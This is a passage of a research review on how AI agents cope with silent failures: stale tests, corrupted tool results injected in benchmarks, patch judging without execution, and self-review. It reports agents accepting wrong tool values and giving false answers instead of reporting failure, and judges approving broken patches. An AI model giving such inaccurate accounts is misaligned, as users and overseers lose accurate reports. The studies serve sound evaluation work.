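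### Did the agents notice the test and leave it alone?

Whether a passing test needs to change is partly a matter of judgement, as the disagreement over `unwrap()` showed. Because TEBench scores only edits, an agent that never looked at `unwrap()` gets the same score as one that read it and decided it was fine. The prompt's instruction to make minimal edits also favours leaving a passing test alone. To tell whether agents missed a test or chose not to change it, researchers would have to read the agents' reasoning or ask them about individual tests.

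In real projects, too, agents tend to leave existing tests unchanged. Milanese and colleagues found that, in a typical project, pull requests involving agents were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than comparable human ones to add a test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one. They suggest that an agent can write a new test from the change at hand, but to revise an old one it must work out what the test checks and whether that still matters. They haven't tested this, and they note that developers may instead be giving agents the tasks that call for new tests. Their data also don't separate broken tests from passing ones.

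### What TEBench can't isolate

TEBench compares tests that fail with different tests that pass, and the two sets also differ in how directly they depend on the changed code and how clearly they need an edit. The account of the loop rests on a single run out of roughly 2,200, chosen because the task contained all three types of test. The lack of a failure signal is probably a major cause, since it explains the order in which the agent made its discoveries in jsoup and where it stopped. But TEBench can't show how much of the 24-point gap in F1 the missing signal accounts for.

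A cleaner experiment would keep the test and the code change the same and vary only whether the test fails. In jsoup, for example, researchers could remove the call to `stripNewlines()` from `unwrap()`, so that the test fails on the new layout, and see how many more agents then update the test. Fault-injection experiments on tools come closer to this design because they can put either a fault that raises an error or a silent one into the same task.

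## Does the same gap appear when tools return wrong values?

Yes, the gap is large even in experiments that keep the task the same and change only how the tool fails. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents noticed 91.3% of loud failures but only 58.8% of silent ones. Zhu and colleagues found a gap of 37 percentage points in how often agents recover. The missing error message probably explains only part of the gap, because a wrong value also lets the agent continue the task.

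### How fault injection works

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system copes. Engineers have long done this to computers and online services. To test an agent, researchers put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer passes most calls through unchanged but replaces the result of a chosen one. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest of several hotels and looks up a price:

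```
No fault:  {"status": 200, "hotel": "Park", "price": 180}
Loud:      {"status": 503, "message": "Service unavailable"}
Silent:    {"status": 200, "hotel": "Park", "price": 108}
```

The model, request and tools are the same in all three cases. So if agents book the right hotel less often after the silent fault than after the loud one, over enough runs to rule out chance, the replaced result must be the cause.

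### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this experiment with a calculator. They gave 300 short equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Each equation came with a false calculator result that had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong magnitude (205 instead of 25, for example). The models tended to copy the false result, often with an invented justification, and their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

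Models were more accurate when a two-sentence disclaimer warned them that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which already scored 86% and 93%, gained two or three points.

In another test, Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's result. The larger models rejected most of the false results, even for equations they couldn't solve themselves. They were better at spotting errors that changed more of the result's characters, and much worse when the correct answer was above a million.

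The calculator is an easy case, though, because the model had one result to judge and could redo the sum. An agent halfway through a booking has other things to do, and it can't check the price of a hotel room by calculating it.

### What agents notice in longer tasks

Kraishan tested the question on longer tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. The 24 tasks have a median of five user requests each, and each faulty run contains one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault are visible failures: a timeout, a tool that has disappeared, and a call that fails because a parameter was renamed. In the fourth, silent corruption, the call succeeds and the result has the right format, but the fault has changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a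 field. Repeating the call returns the correct value.

The study covers Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an ordinary instruct version. None of the six is close to the frontier in December 2026. The study excluded 226 of its 1,920 trials because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In the rest, another language model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told which trials contained a fault.

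| Condition | Agent noticed a problem (%) | Same end state as a fault-free run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| No fault | 26.8 | 63.3 |

Agents noticed all three loud faults about equally often, although each calls for a different response (trying again, finding another tool, or rewriting the call). The fairest comparison is between timeouts and silent corruption, since both typically occurred at the second step. Agents noticed timeouts more often, by 33 percentage points. The detection rate for silent corruption is rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 71%, but even the top of that range is well below the rate for loud faults.

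The 26.8% comes from fault-free trials in which the agent reported a problem even though the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be complaints that agents would have made without a fault.

Kraishan hand-coded a sample of trials and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of the 92 that both had coded, a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A finer scheme, which separated agents that missed an anomaly from those that saw it and explained it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, but none of the study's conclusions rely on that scheme. Because the study judges awareness from text, an agent that noticed a fault but said nothing counts as having missed it. Agents seem likely to comment more readily on error messages than on odd values, which would exaggerate the gap.

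### Was there anything to notice?

Missing a fault is a mistake only if the agent could have detected it. Agents missed 41% of the silent faults in Kraishan's study. Some of these may have been plausible numbers, such as a share price of 195 instead of 150, but the study doesn't report those separately.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated shops and airlines. In one fault, the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, but that helps only if it does so before telling the customer that the flight has changed. The researchers therefore recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared and when the agent first used the affected information.

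Across 1,191 runs with a fault, the researchers found 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent used the information in only 17 of these runs, and afterward in the other 27. The study included only faults that an ordinary tool call could expose in time, so the agents in those 27 runs could have checked but didn't. A single figure for how often agents accept false values combines two different failures, ignoring evidence and not looking for it.

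Zhu and colleagues dealt with the problem in their benchmark, ToolMaze, by requiring every corrupted result to be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without any outside check. Their instructions for generating the faults include a count of 10 beside an empty list, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and a record last updated before its creation date. An agent that misses one of these faults therefore had enough evidence to detect it.

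### Recovery on ToolMaze

ToolMaze has 400 basic tasks, each a chain of at least five calls to simulated tools. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and published the results in June 2026. The faults are loud or silent, and transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry works. A permanent fault affects every call to that tool, so the agent has to use another tool or, if there is no other route, stop and report the problem.

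Doing any of these when the situation calls for it counts as recovery. The recovery rate leaves out runs in which the agent never met the fault:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault}}$$

These are averages over the nine models, whose prompt included a warning about faulty tools. The silent rates are calculated from the published loud rates and gaps.

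| | Transient (%) | Permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Silent | 27.7 | 17.6 |
| Gap (points) | 53.75 | 20.54 |

The average gap is about 37 points, and every model shows one. It looks much smaller for permanent faults, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a floor effect. Agents recover from only 38.1% of permanent faults even with an error message, because they have to find another route or recognise that none exists. The rate can't fall below zero, so removing the message can lower it by at most 38.1 points. The relative drops are closer, at about 66% for transient faults and 54% for permanent ones.

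The recovery rate depends on both whether a model detects a problem and whether it acts on it. In one case that Zhu and colleagues describe, the model detected that a tool was permanently returning corrupted data but called the next tool anyway. That run scores the same as one in which the model detected nothing wrong.

### Is it the missing error or the false value?

In most of these experiments, the agent's earlier choices affect when or whether it encounters the fault. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed that source of variation. They recorded real e-commerce workflows and replayed each one up to a chosen point, where they gave the agent a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure. The agent then continued on its own and could repeat the recorded calls to get the correct data. In their example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which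 mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the faulty tool labels the user's interest as "blockchain".

Across 167 such points and ten models, agents succeeded roughly half as often with a silent error as with the correct value. Silent errors were also consistently harder for agents than obvious failures at the same point. This is strong evidence that the gap is real, since every agent had the same history when it met the fault.

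But the silent version still differs from the loud one in two ways. It carries no error, and it contains a false value that the agent can use. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these two differences. They kept the task, the tool and the point of failure fixed and returned either a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. They checked each final answer against the truth, with 27 tasks, four models and three runs of each.

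| Tool's response | Correct answer (%) | False answer (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Data unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The empty result also raises no error, but agents gave false answers only about 4 points more often than when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. With misleading data, the difference was 19 points. So most of the gap in this experiment seems to come from the false content rather than the missing error message. The comparison is imperfect because an empty result looks suspicious in itself, as Li and colleagues pointed out about the people-search service. None of these studies included the cleaner test of returning the same wrong value with and without an error flag.

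The effect also varies by model. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 25% of runs with misleading data and in none when the data was unavailable. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, gave false answers almost as often when the data was unavailable (33%) as when it was misleading (37%).

### Where the false value goes

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds on it. In the main part of their study, the agent repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of the 609 runs that contained partial or malformed data. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750, because a truncated read had returned half the rows. The researchers label such answers fabrications, which is a little harsh because the agent had correctly added up the rows it received.

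Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tracked how false values carried into later steps. Their benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and an agent has to search for the tools it needs. They replaced some useful tools with broken ones but always left at least one working route to the answer. Some broken tools failed loudly, with a message such as "endpoint unavailable". Others failed silently by returning a wrong value, in their example a refund status of "tuna".

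Across the four models whose follow-up behaviour was analysed, agents passed the false value into a later tool call 42.2% of the time. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. After a loud failure it was 0%, which is close to automatic because an error message contains no value to reuse. The 42.2% is more informative, particularly if many of the false values were as odd as "tuna". When only one working route remained, silent faults also lowered accuracy more than loud faults did, and more than tools with a similar name but a different function, for every model Liu and colleagues compared.

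Kraishan's results on end states seem to contradict this. After silent corruption, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, compared with 63.3% of runs without a fault. Even two fault-free runs often end in different states because the models' choices are partly random. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the share of matching runs.

This is probably because the measure covers only what the agent changed in the environment. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it to the user, the user gets a false answer but the environment is unaffected. In ToolMaze and RITE, the faults are in values that later steps depend on, so the damage shows up in the scores. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a similar blind spot. In its tests, corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those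 runs still passed.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Kraishan's data, noticing was associated with better recovery among faults of the same kind, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the model. With all faults combined, agents reached the usual end state in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those where they didn't. The combined figures are misleading because agents rarely failed to notice a missing tool, which was the most harmful fault. Zhang and colleagues tested the point more directly by adding a small checker to their agents. The checker made the agents notice errors and fetch the data again more often, but raised final success only a little.

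### Do reasoning models notice more?

Kraishan's study suggests that the same gap does not appear when tools return wrong values. Compared with their instruct counterparts on the same task and fault, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference well within chance. The drop in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For Claude, whether the drop was significant depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it was not significant. These figures combine loud and silent faults, so they don't show how reasoning affects silent ones.

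They also depend on what the agent wrote. A reasoning model may spot a bad result while deliberating and change course without mentioning it, which the judge would record as a miss. That would produce the pattern in the data, with fewer remarks and more changes of plan. Alternatively, as Kraishan suggests, deliberation may be better at generating alternatives than at checking returned values.

Kaynar and colleagues measured the effect by grading final answers instead of relying on the agent's remarks. They ran the same four models with and without written step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, and from 38% to 52% when the tool returned only part of the data. The share of correct answers barely changed. So reasoning mostly replaced false answers with honest reports of failure, which is still a considerable benefit to anyone who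 uses the answers.

This is the better evidence on whether reasoning protects against silent faults, and it indicates that reasoning does, though far from completely. Both findings can be true because asking a model to think before acting is a different change from replacing it with a related model that was trained differently.

### Do larger models recover more?

Larger models recover from faults somewhat more often, but the improvement is slow. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of model size for the six open-weight models on ToolMaze. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults.

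They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that scaling alone doesn't provide. The trend is suggestive, but it is based on only six models. These come from four developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from differences in training. The recovery figure also combines loud and silent faults, so it can't show whether larger models are catching up on silent ones.

General ability is also a poor guide to how often a model gives false answers. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in similar shares of runs with a fault, 67.6% and 62.9%. But Haiku gave false answers in 19.0% of these runs, while DeepSeek usually reported its failures and gave false answers in 5.5%.

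### Why did a warning help in one study and not in another?

On ToolMaze, a prompt that described possible tool failures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on transient silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. In Kraishan's study, adding a line that asked for a check after every call barely changed how often agents noticed silent faults (60.6% without the line, 59.6% with it). The studies used different warning wording, models, faults and outcome measures, and all four differences probably affected the results.

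Kraishan's line was an instruction to check briefly whether each result was what the agent expected, with no hint of what a bad result might look like or what to do about one. The ToolMaze prompt had a warning that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and it listed missing fields, unreasonable values and data of the wrong type as things to look for. It also included a note that other combinations of tools might work and an instruction to stop and report the problem if nothing did. Its sample final message mentioned corrupted data "after retry", which hints that the agent should retry after a transient fault.

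The standard prompts also differed. Kraishan's already included an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so both groups had some warning. The one on ToolMaze didn't mention failure and required the agent to complete every sub-task.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same ToolMaze prompt affected models very differently. The table shows success rates for six of the nine models.

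| Model | No fault (%) | Silent transient fault, standard prompt (%) | Silent transient fault, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 6.75 | 43.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 5.75 | 27.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 12.00 | 25.50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 8.00 | 14.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 | 3.25 | 9.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 | 9.50 | 9.25 |

The warning that made Gemini succeed six times as often did not help MiniMax-M2.7. Kraishan tested the extra line on only two models, the reasoning and instruct versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, with fewer than 100 silent faults in each arm. If Haiku responds to warnings more like MiniMax than like Gemini, even the longer prompt might not have helped it much.

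The type of fault matters because a warning helps only if the agent can detect the fault. Every silent fault on ToolMaze is obvious to a reader who looks, but an agent may not be able to tell by reading that a number has changed by 30%. Sun and colleagues' calculator faults were closer to ToolMaze's because the model could redo the calculation, and a short disclaimer worked there. Kraishan suggests that the disclaimer worked because those models had only one output to judge, while an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to follow. But the ToolMaze agents were also in the middle of a task, and several improved a great deal when warned.

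The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's extra line could have improved only the noticing rate, which was already about 60%. The ToolMaze prompt could raise success by helping agents notice a fault or by telling them how to respond, and for some models the advice on responding seems to help a lot. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on loud transient faults, which are easy to notice, rose from 49.00% to 75.50%.

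Kaynar and colleagues tested a third warning, and their results fit this account. They told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that hadn't come from a tool. False answers after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data they went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up half the rows is obeying the instruction, because every number it used came from a tool.

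So a warning seems most likely to work when the fault is visible in the output, the prompt describes what to look for and how to respond, and the model can use the advice. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, for example by running the ToolMaze prompt on Kraishan's tasks. Even in the best case, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the warning only narrowed the gap between loud and silent transient faults, from 53 points under the standard prompt to 22. With the warning, the model succeeded on 65.25% of tasks with a loud fault and 43.25% of those with a silent one.

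## How well can models find errors by reasoning alone?

Models find errors quite well when they have a correct answer to compare against, but much less well when they have to find the problem themselves. Given a correct fix for comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 93% of code patches correctly without running them. But when researchers gave four models source code from real projects and asked them to find the hidden bugs, the best average score in a single pass was 13 out of 100. Reasoning alone can't detect some silent failures, because the model sees only what it would see if nothing had gone wrong.

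### Evidence in view and evidence absent

A model can work out that jsoup's `unwrap()` test is stale without running anything, because it can read the evidence in the code change, the test and the helper function.

The people-search count of 160,884 was a different matter, because nothing in the response showed that the server had dropped the company-size filter. Let $E$ be everything the model has read so far. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a fault after reading it:

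$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid E)}{P(\text{no fault}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{fault})}{P(E\mid \text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}$$

If the model doesn't know roughly how many vice presidents work at firms of that size, a working filter seems about as likely to return 160,884 as a broken one. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, and the odds of a fault barely change from what they were before the search. Thinking longer about the number doesn't change this. The model can decide to run a second query, but the new evidence then comes from the query.

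Most code falls between these cases. The evidence is in the project, but the model has to open the right file to see it. The studies below all concern errors of this kind or errors already in view, so their scores don't apply to cases like the people-search count.

### Comparing two patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how well agents understand code they can't run. In the main task, the agent received two patches (sets of code changes) for the same problem and had to decide whether the project's tests would give identical results for both. The researchers ran the tests to get the right answers. The agent could search and read the project and run its own small Python scripts, but it couldn't run the project's code or look at the project's history.

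They compared ordinary reasoning with a method they call semi-formal. The agent fills in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing the relevant tests through the code, and drawing a conclusion. If it concludes that the patches differ, it has to name a test that gives different results. The agent writes this proof in ordinary language, so no program checks it.

One pair of patches comes from Django, a Python web framework. Both are meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. In simplified form:

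```python
# Patch 1: pad the year to four digits, keep the last two
format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2: divide by 100, print the remainder as two digits
"%02d" % (year % 100)
```

With ordinary reasoning, the agent took `format()` to be Python's built-in function. On that assumption both patches print "76" for the year 476, so it called them equivalent. The template made it look up the definition. In outline, the argument then went like this:

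```
Premise:     Patch 1 calls format() on the year, a plain integer.

This file defines its own format(), which Python finds before the built-in. That version needs a date, but the call passes an integer. The call fails because an integer has no day attribute.

Conclusion:  The test for years before 1000 fails with Patch 1
             and passes with Patch 2. They are not equivalent.
```

The researchers first had Opus 4.5 judge 170 pairs chosen to be hard. The published percentages imply that 70 of these pairs gave different test results and 100 gave the same.

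| | Ordinary reasoning | Semi-formal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 170 pairs (%) | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| On the 70 pairs that differ (%) | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| On the 100 equivalent pairs (%) | 78.0 | 93.0 |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from equivalent pairs, where the agent's false claims of a difference fell from 22 to 7. It missed 15 real differences with ordinary reasoning and 12 with the template. Missed differences matter more for silent failures, and the reduction of three in 70 could easily be chance.

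The judge compared 200 patches, which another agent had written for real bug reports, with the developers' own fixes, and it could read the tests. Half of the patches were correct. With the template, Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 91.5%. Opus did no better by exploring the project without the template (87.0%) than in a single call that included the full text of the changed files (87.5%). A simple measure of text similarity reached 73%, although the researchers chose its threshold using the same data.

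This task is close to judging a stale test, but it leaves out the hardest step. The `unwrap()` test passes on both the old and the new jsoup code, so the two versions are equivalent by that test alone. To find the problem those passes hide, an agent must predict them and also judge that the test should have told the two versions apart. Ugare and Chandra didn't measure that judgment.

### Errors in the reasoning itself

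A model can misread evidence even when it has it in view. Ugare and Chandra examined Opus 4.5's remaining mistakes on real patches and found that it sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it. Sometimes it noticed a difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. It also guessed what outside libraries did from their function names when it couldn't see the source code. In those cases the evidence was missing, and the model should have said so.

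*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a guess. Two C++ snippets differ only in that one checks for a missing value with `has_value()` and the other with `IsEmpty()`. The agent couldn't see either definition, but it declared the snippets equivalent because functions with those names are usually opposites. When the researchers supplied the definitions, the agent still got the answer wrong.

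They also show a mistake in a few lines of fully visible code. A loop continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The computer evaluates this from left to right, so it reads `str[i]` before checking that `i` is within the string. If the loop starts beyond the end, the first read is already unsafe. In several runs, the Gemini models they used reported that the length check protected the read, though in other runs the models gave a better answer.

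To catch errors like these, Sistla and colleagues translated the agent's explanation into logical facts and had a program check whether those facts supported the verdict. On 20 questions about equivalence, this caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong verdicts. The program didn't check whether the facts were true of the code, so it could still accept a valid argument based on a false premise.

Longer reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one of Ugare and Chandra's code questions, the agent carefully traced five functions and concluded that a safety check was necessary, but it had missed a later function that already handled the same case.

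### When there is no correct fix to compare with

In ordinary work, an agent doesn't have the developer's fix. In October 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (*Agentic Interpretation*) retested the semi-formal template without giving the judges that fix. The judges received a patch, the project and the text of the tests, and predicted whether the tests would pass. The projects were also newer than the models, so the models were less likely to have memorized the real fix.

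On 128 patches, half of them good, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.5% of the time as a plain agent and 68.8% with the template. On 200 patches from a second, harder benchmark, it scored 65.5% and 69.0%. These are single runs, so the differences between the two methods may be noise. But both methods scored far below the 93% an older model reached with a reference fix.

In the published scores, these judges mostly erred by approving code that didn't work. On the first set, the plain Opus agent rejected 29 of the 64 bad patches and wrongly rejected 4 of the 64 good ones. GLM-5 rejected only 10 of the bad ones. Other set-ups, though, can make models reject too much correct code.

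The reference fix probably accounts for much of the drop, since it shows the judge where to look and what the right behaviour is. The test sets also differ in other ways. For the first, the researchers mostly chose problems on which some submitted patches had passed and others had failed, so a judge can't do well by guessing from a problem's difficulty. Nobody has run the same judge on the same patches with and without the fix, which would show how much the fix contributes.

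He, Wang and colleagues built a stricter version of the template into the harness. The model must cite a line of code for each claim it submits, and the harness rejects a verdict that contradicts those claims or leaves a required part blank. GLM-5's F1 at identifying bad patches rose from 25.6% to 54.3% on the first set. The gain for Opus 4.8 was too small for them to claim an effect. The harness checks only that the cited line exists, so the model can still misread it.

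Other researchers have trained models to judge patches without running them. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracies of 74.0% and 75.2% on patches from two coding agents. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 67% on each, because about two thirds of one agent's patches were correct and about two thirds of the other's were wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that such judges can respond to the style of a patch rather than to whether it works.

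In *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the judge does have a reference fix. It writes two to four questions about the patch, such as what else in the project might break, sends a separate agent to look for each answer, and then scores the patch. The researchers measured the judge by AUC, the probability that a random correct patch scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The *Dockerless* judge reached 81.0% on one benchmark and 72.1% on another with more programming languages. GPT-5.4, prompted directly as a judge, reached 75.9% and 59.5%.

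Even so, such a fallible judge works well as a training reward. Zeng and colleagues trained a small coding model by reinforcement learning, once with real test results as the reward and once with their judge. The model's success rate on the main benchmark rose from 60.6% to 62.4% with tests and to 62.0% with the judge. Training can tolerate individual mistakes because it averages over many patches, but that averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular patch is safe.

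### Tests that expect the old behaviour

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) examined a more basic skill, reading a short program and predicting its output. They took programs for which a model had already written a fully passing set of tests, changed each program slightly, and asked the same model to write tests for the changed version in a new session, without seeing the original. The study covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 22,374 altered programs in Java and Python.

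One program reads a number `n`, then `n` words, and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that it ignores the last word. GPT-5.2 then wrote a test with ten different words and expected the answer 10, but the changed program prints 9.

After changes like this, which altered the program's behaviour, the new tests had an average pass rate of 66.5%. Across all models, the researchers collected 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. Of the failing tests, 23,737 (99.0%) passed on the original program and ran the changed code. So about one test in five matched the program's old behaviour, although the model was given only the new version.

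Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns remembered from training. That is possible, but a model might also overlook a one-line change, or notice it and take it for a bug. The researchers did not describe what the program was for, and a loop that skips the last word looks like a mistake. If it were one, a test that expects 10 would be correct. But the prompt asked for tests that pass, so these tests were wrong for the task whatever the reason.

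The drop from 100% also exaggerates the effect of the changes. The researchers kept a program only if the model's first tests all passed, so a second attempt would probably do worse even on the same code. The pass rate fell to 78.9% even after edits that didn't affect behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`. After changes in behaviour, pass rates varied a lot between models. The best was 82.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and the small Nemotron-3-Nano scored 40.7%.

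An agent that runs the tests will see these wrong expectations fail. But if the agent is only reviewing an existing test, the same misreading is silent, because an outdated expectation looks right to an agent that has missed the change.

### Does a second look help?

Asking a model to check its own work can make its answers less accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, and it often replaced a correct option with another plausible one.

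When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose instead. GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% on the mathematics, and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't detect when one was needed. Huang and colleagues' result matters for silent failures because the agent gets no error message to show that something needs correcting.

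Those models are now very old. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) found that having a model review its own answer often does help, depending on the task. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Checking a proposed answer to these problems is much easier than finding one.

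| Model | Satisfiability, first answer (%) | After review (%) | BBEH multiple choice, first answer (%) | After review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Haiku's score on its multiple-choice questions barely changed because its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. It corrected wrong answers to 12.75% of the questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 13.25%, which was more than a third of those it had got right. On satisfiability problems, it replaced no correct answers with wrong ones.

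So the 2023 conclusion is too strong for current models, but its explanation is still well supported. Models improve their answers when they can check them reliably, and Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the BBEH tasks that other models had rated as easier to verify. They didn't compare the review with using the same computation to generate several fresh answers, which Huang and colleagues had recommended as the fair comparison, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

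Small models seem to benefit less. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) argues that if such a model can't improve even with access to the correct answer, it certainly can't do so alone. According to earlier work summarised in *AhaPro* (2026), it helps to tell a model where its mistake is. This fits the results on TEBench, where agents seemed to repair stale tests fairly well but often failed to find them.

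A stale test is hard to catch by self-review because the test passes and the model has no formula to check its verdict against. The model would have to work out which code changes the test could detect, and an instruction to look again doesn't tell it to do that.

### Finding a problem nobody has pointed out

The chance of finding a problem by reading is roughly

$$P(\text{find}) = P(\text{read the right material}) \times P(\text{recognise the problem}\mid\text{read it})$$

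To find a problem, an agent has to open the right files and then recognise the problem in them. When someone gives a model the two items to compare, the first step is already done, and the question makes the second easier by telling the model what kind of problem to look for. In a whole project, the agent has to choose which files to open and decide when it has read enough. If it opens the right files 60% of the time and recognises the problem in 80% of those cases, it finds the problem only 48% of the time.

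Ugare and Chandra also tested whether agents could locate bugs. The agent gets a failing test, without the error message, and has to name the faulty lines. On 90 bugs from Java projects, Opus 4.5 covered every faulty region within its first five guesses for 47.8% of bugs with the template and 43.3% without. The template made little difference for Sonnet 4.5 (30.0% with it and 31.1% without). Opus often failed when the bug was in code that the test didn't call directly. For example, one test called a parser, but the bug was in the class that stored the parser's settings.

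These scores aren't directly comparable to the 93% for patches, where guessing gives 50%. Still, the agent had a sign that something was wrong and a test to start from, and a silent failure provides neither.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark that gives the model no starting point. The model gets about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an invented office worker, and has to find one hidden problem, such as an overdue review that is holding up a project. The researchers score three stages separately: searching for the relevant documents, identifying the problem, and choosing an action with the right details.

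| Model | Search (F1, %) | Identify (score, %) | Resolve (score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 42 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 43 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 43 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19 | 42 | 20 |

The best result for the final stage is 40%. This average includes half marks, so the share of problems that a model resolved completely is probably lower. When a model identified the problem but still chose a poor action, the usual fault was a missing or wrong detail. It picked the wrong type of action in only about 10% of those cases.

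GPT-4.1 mini identified problems as well as GPT-5 did while listing far fewer of the right documents. Pasternak and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reasons. The model may instead have used the documents, which were all in its prompt, and failed to list them. But its poor score for resolving problems suggests that it did miss useful details.

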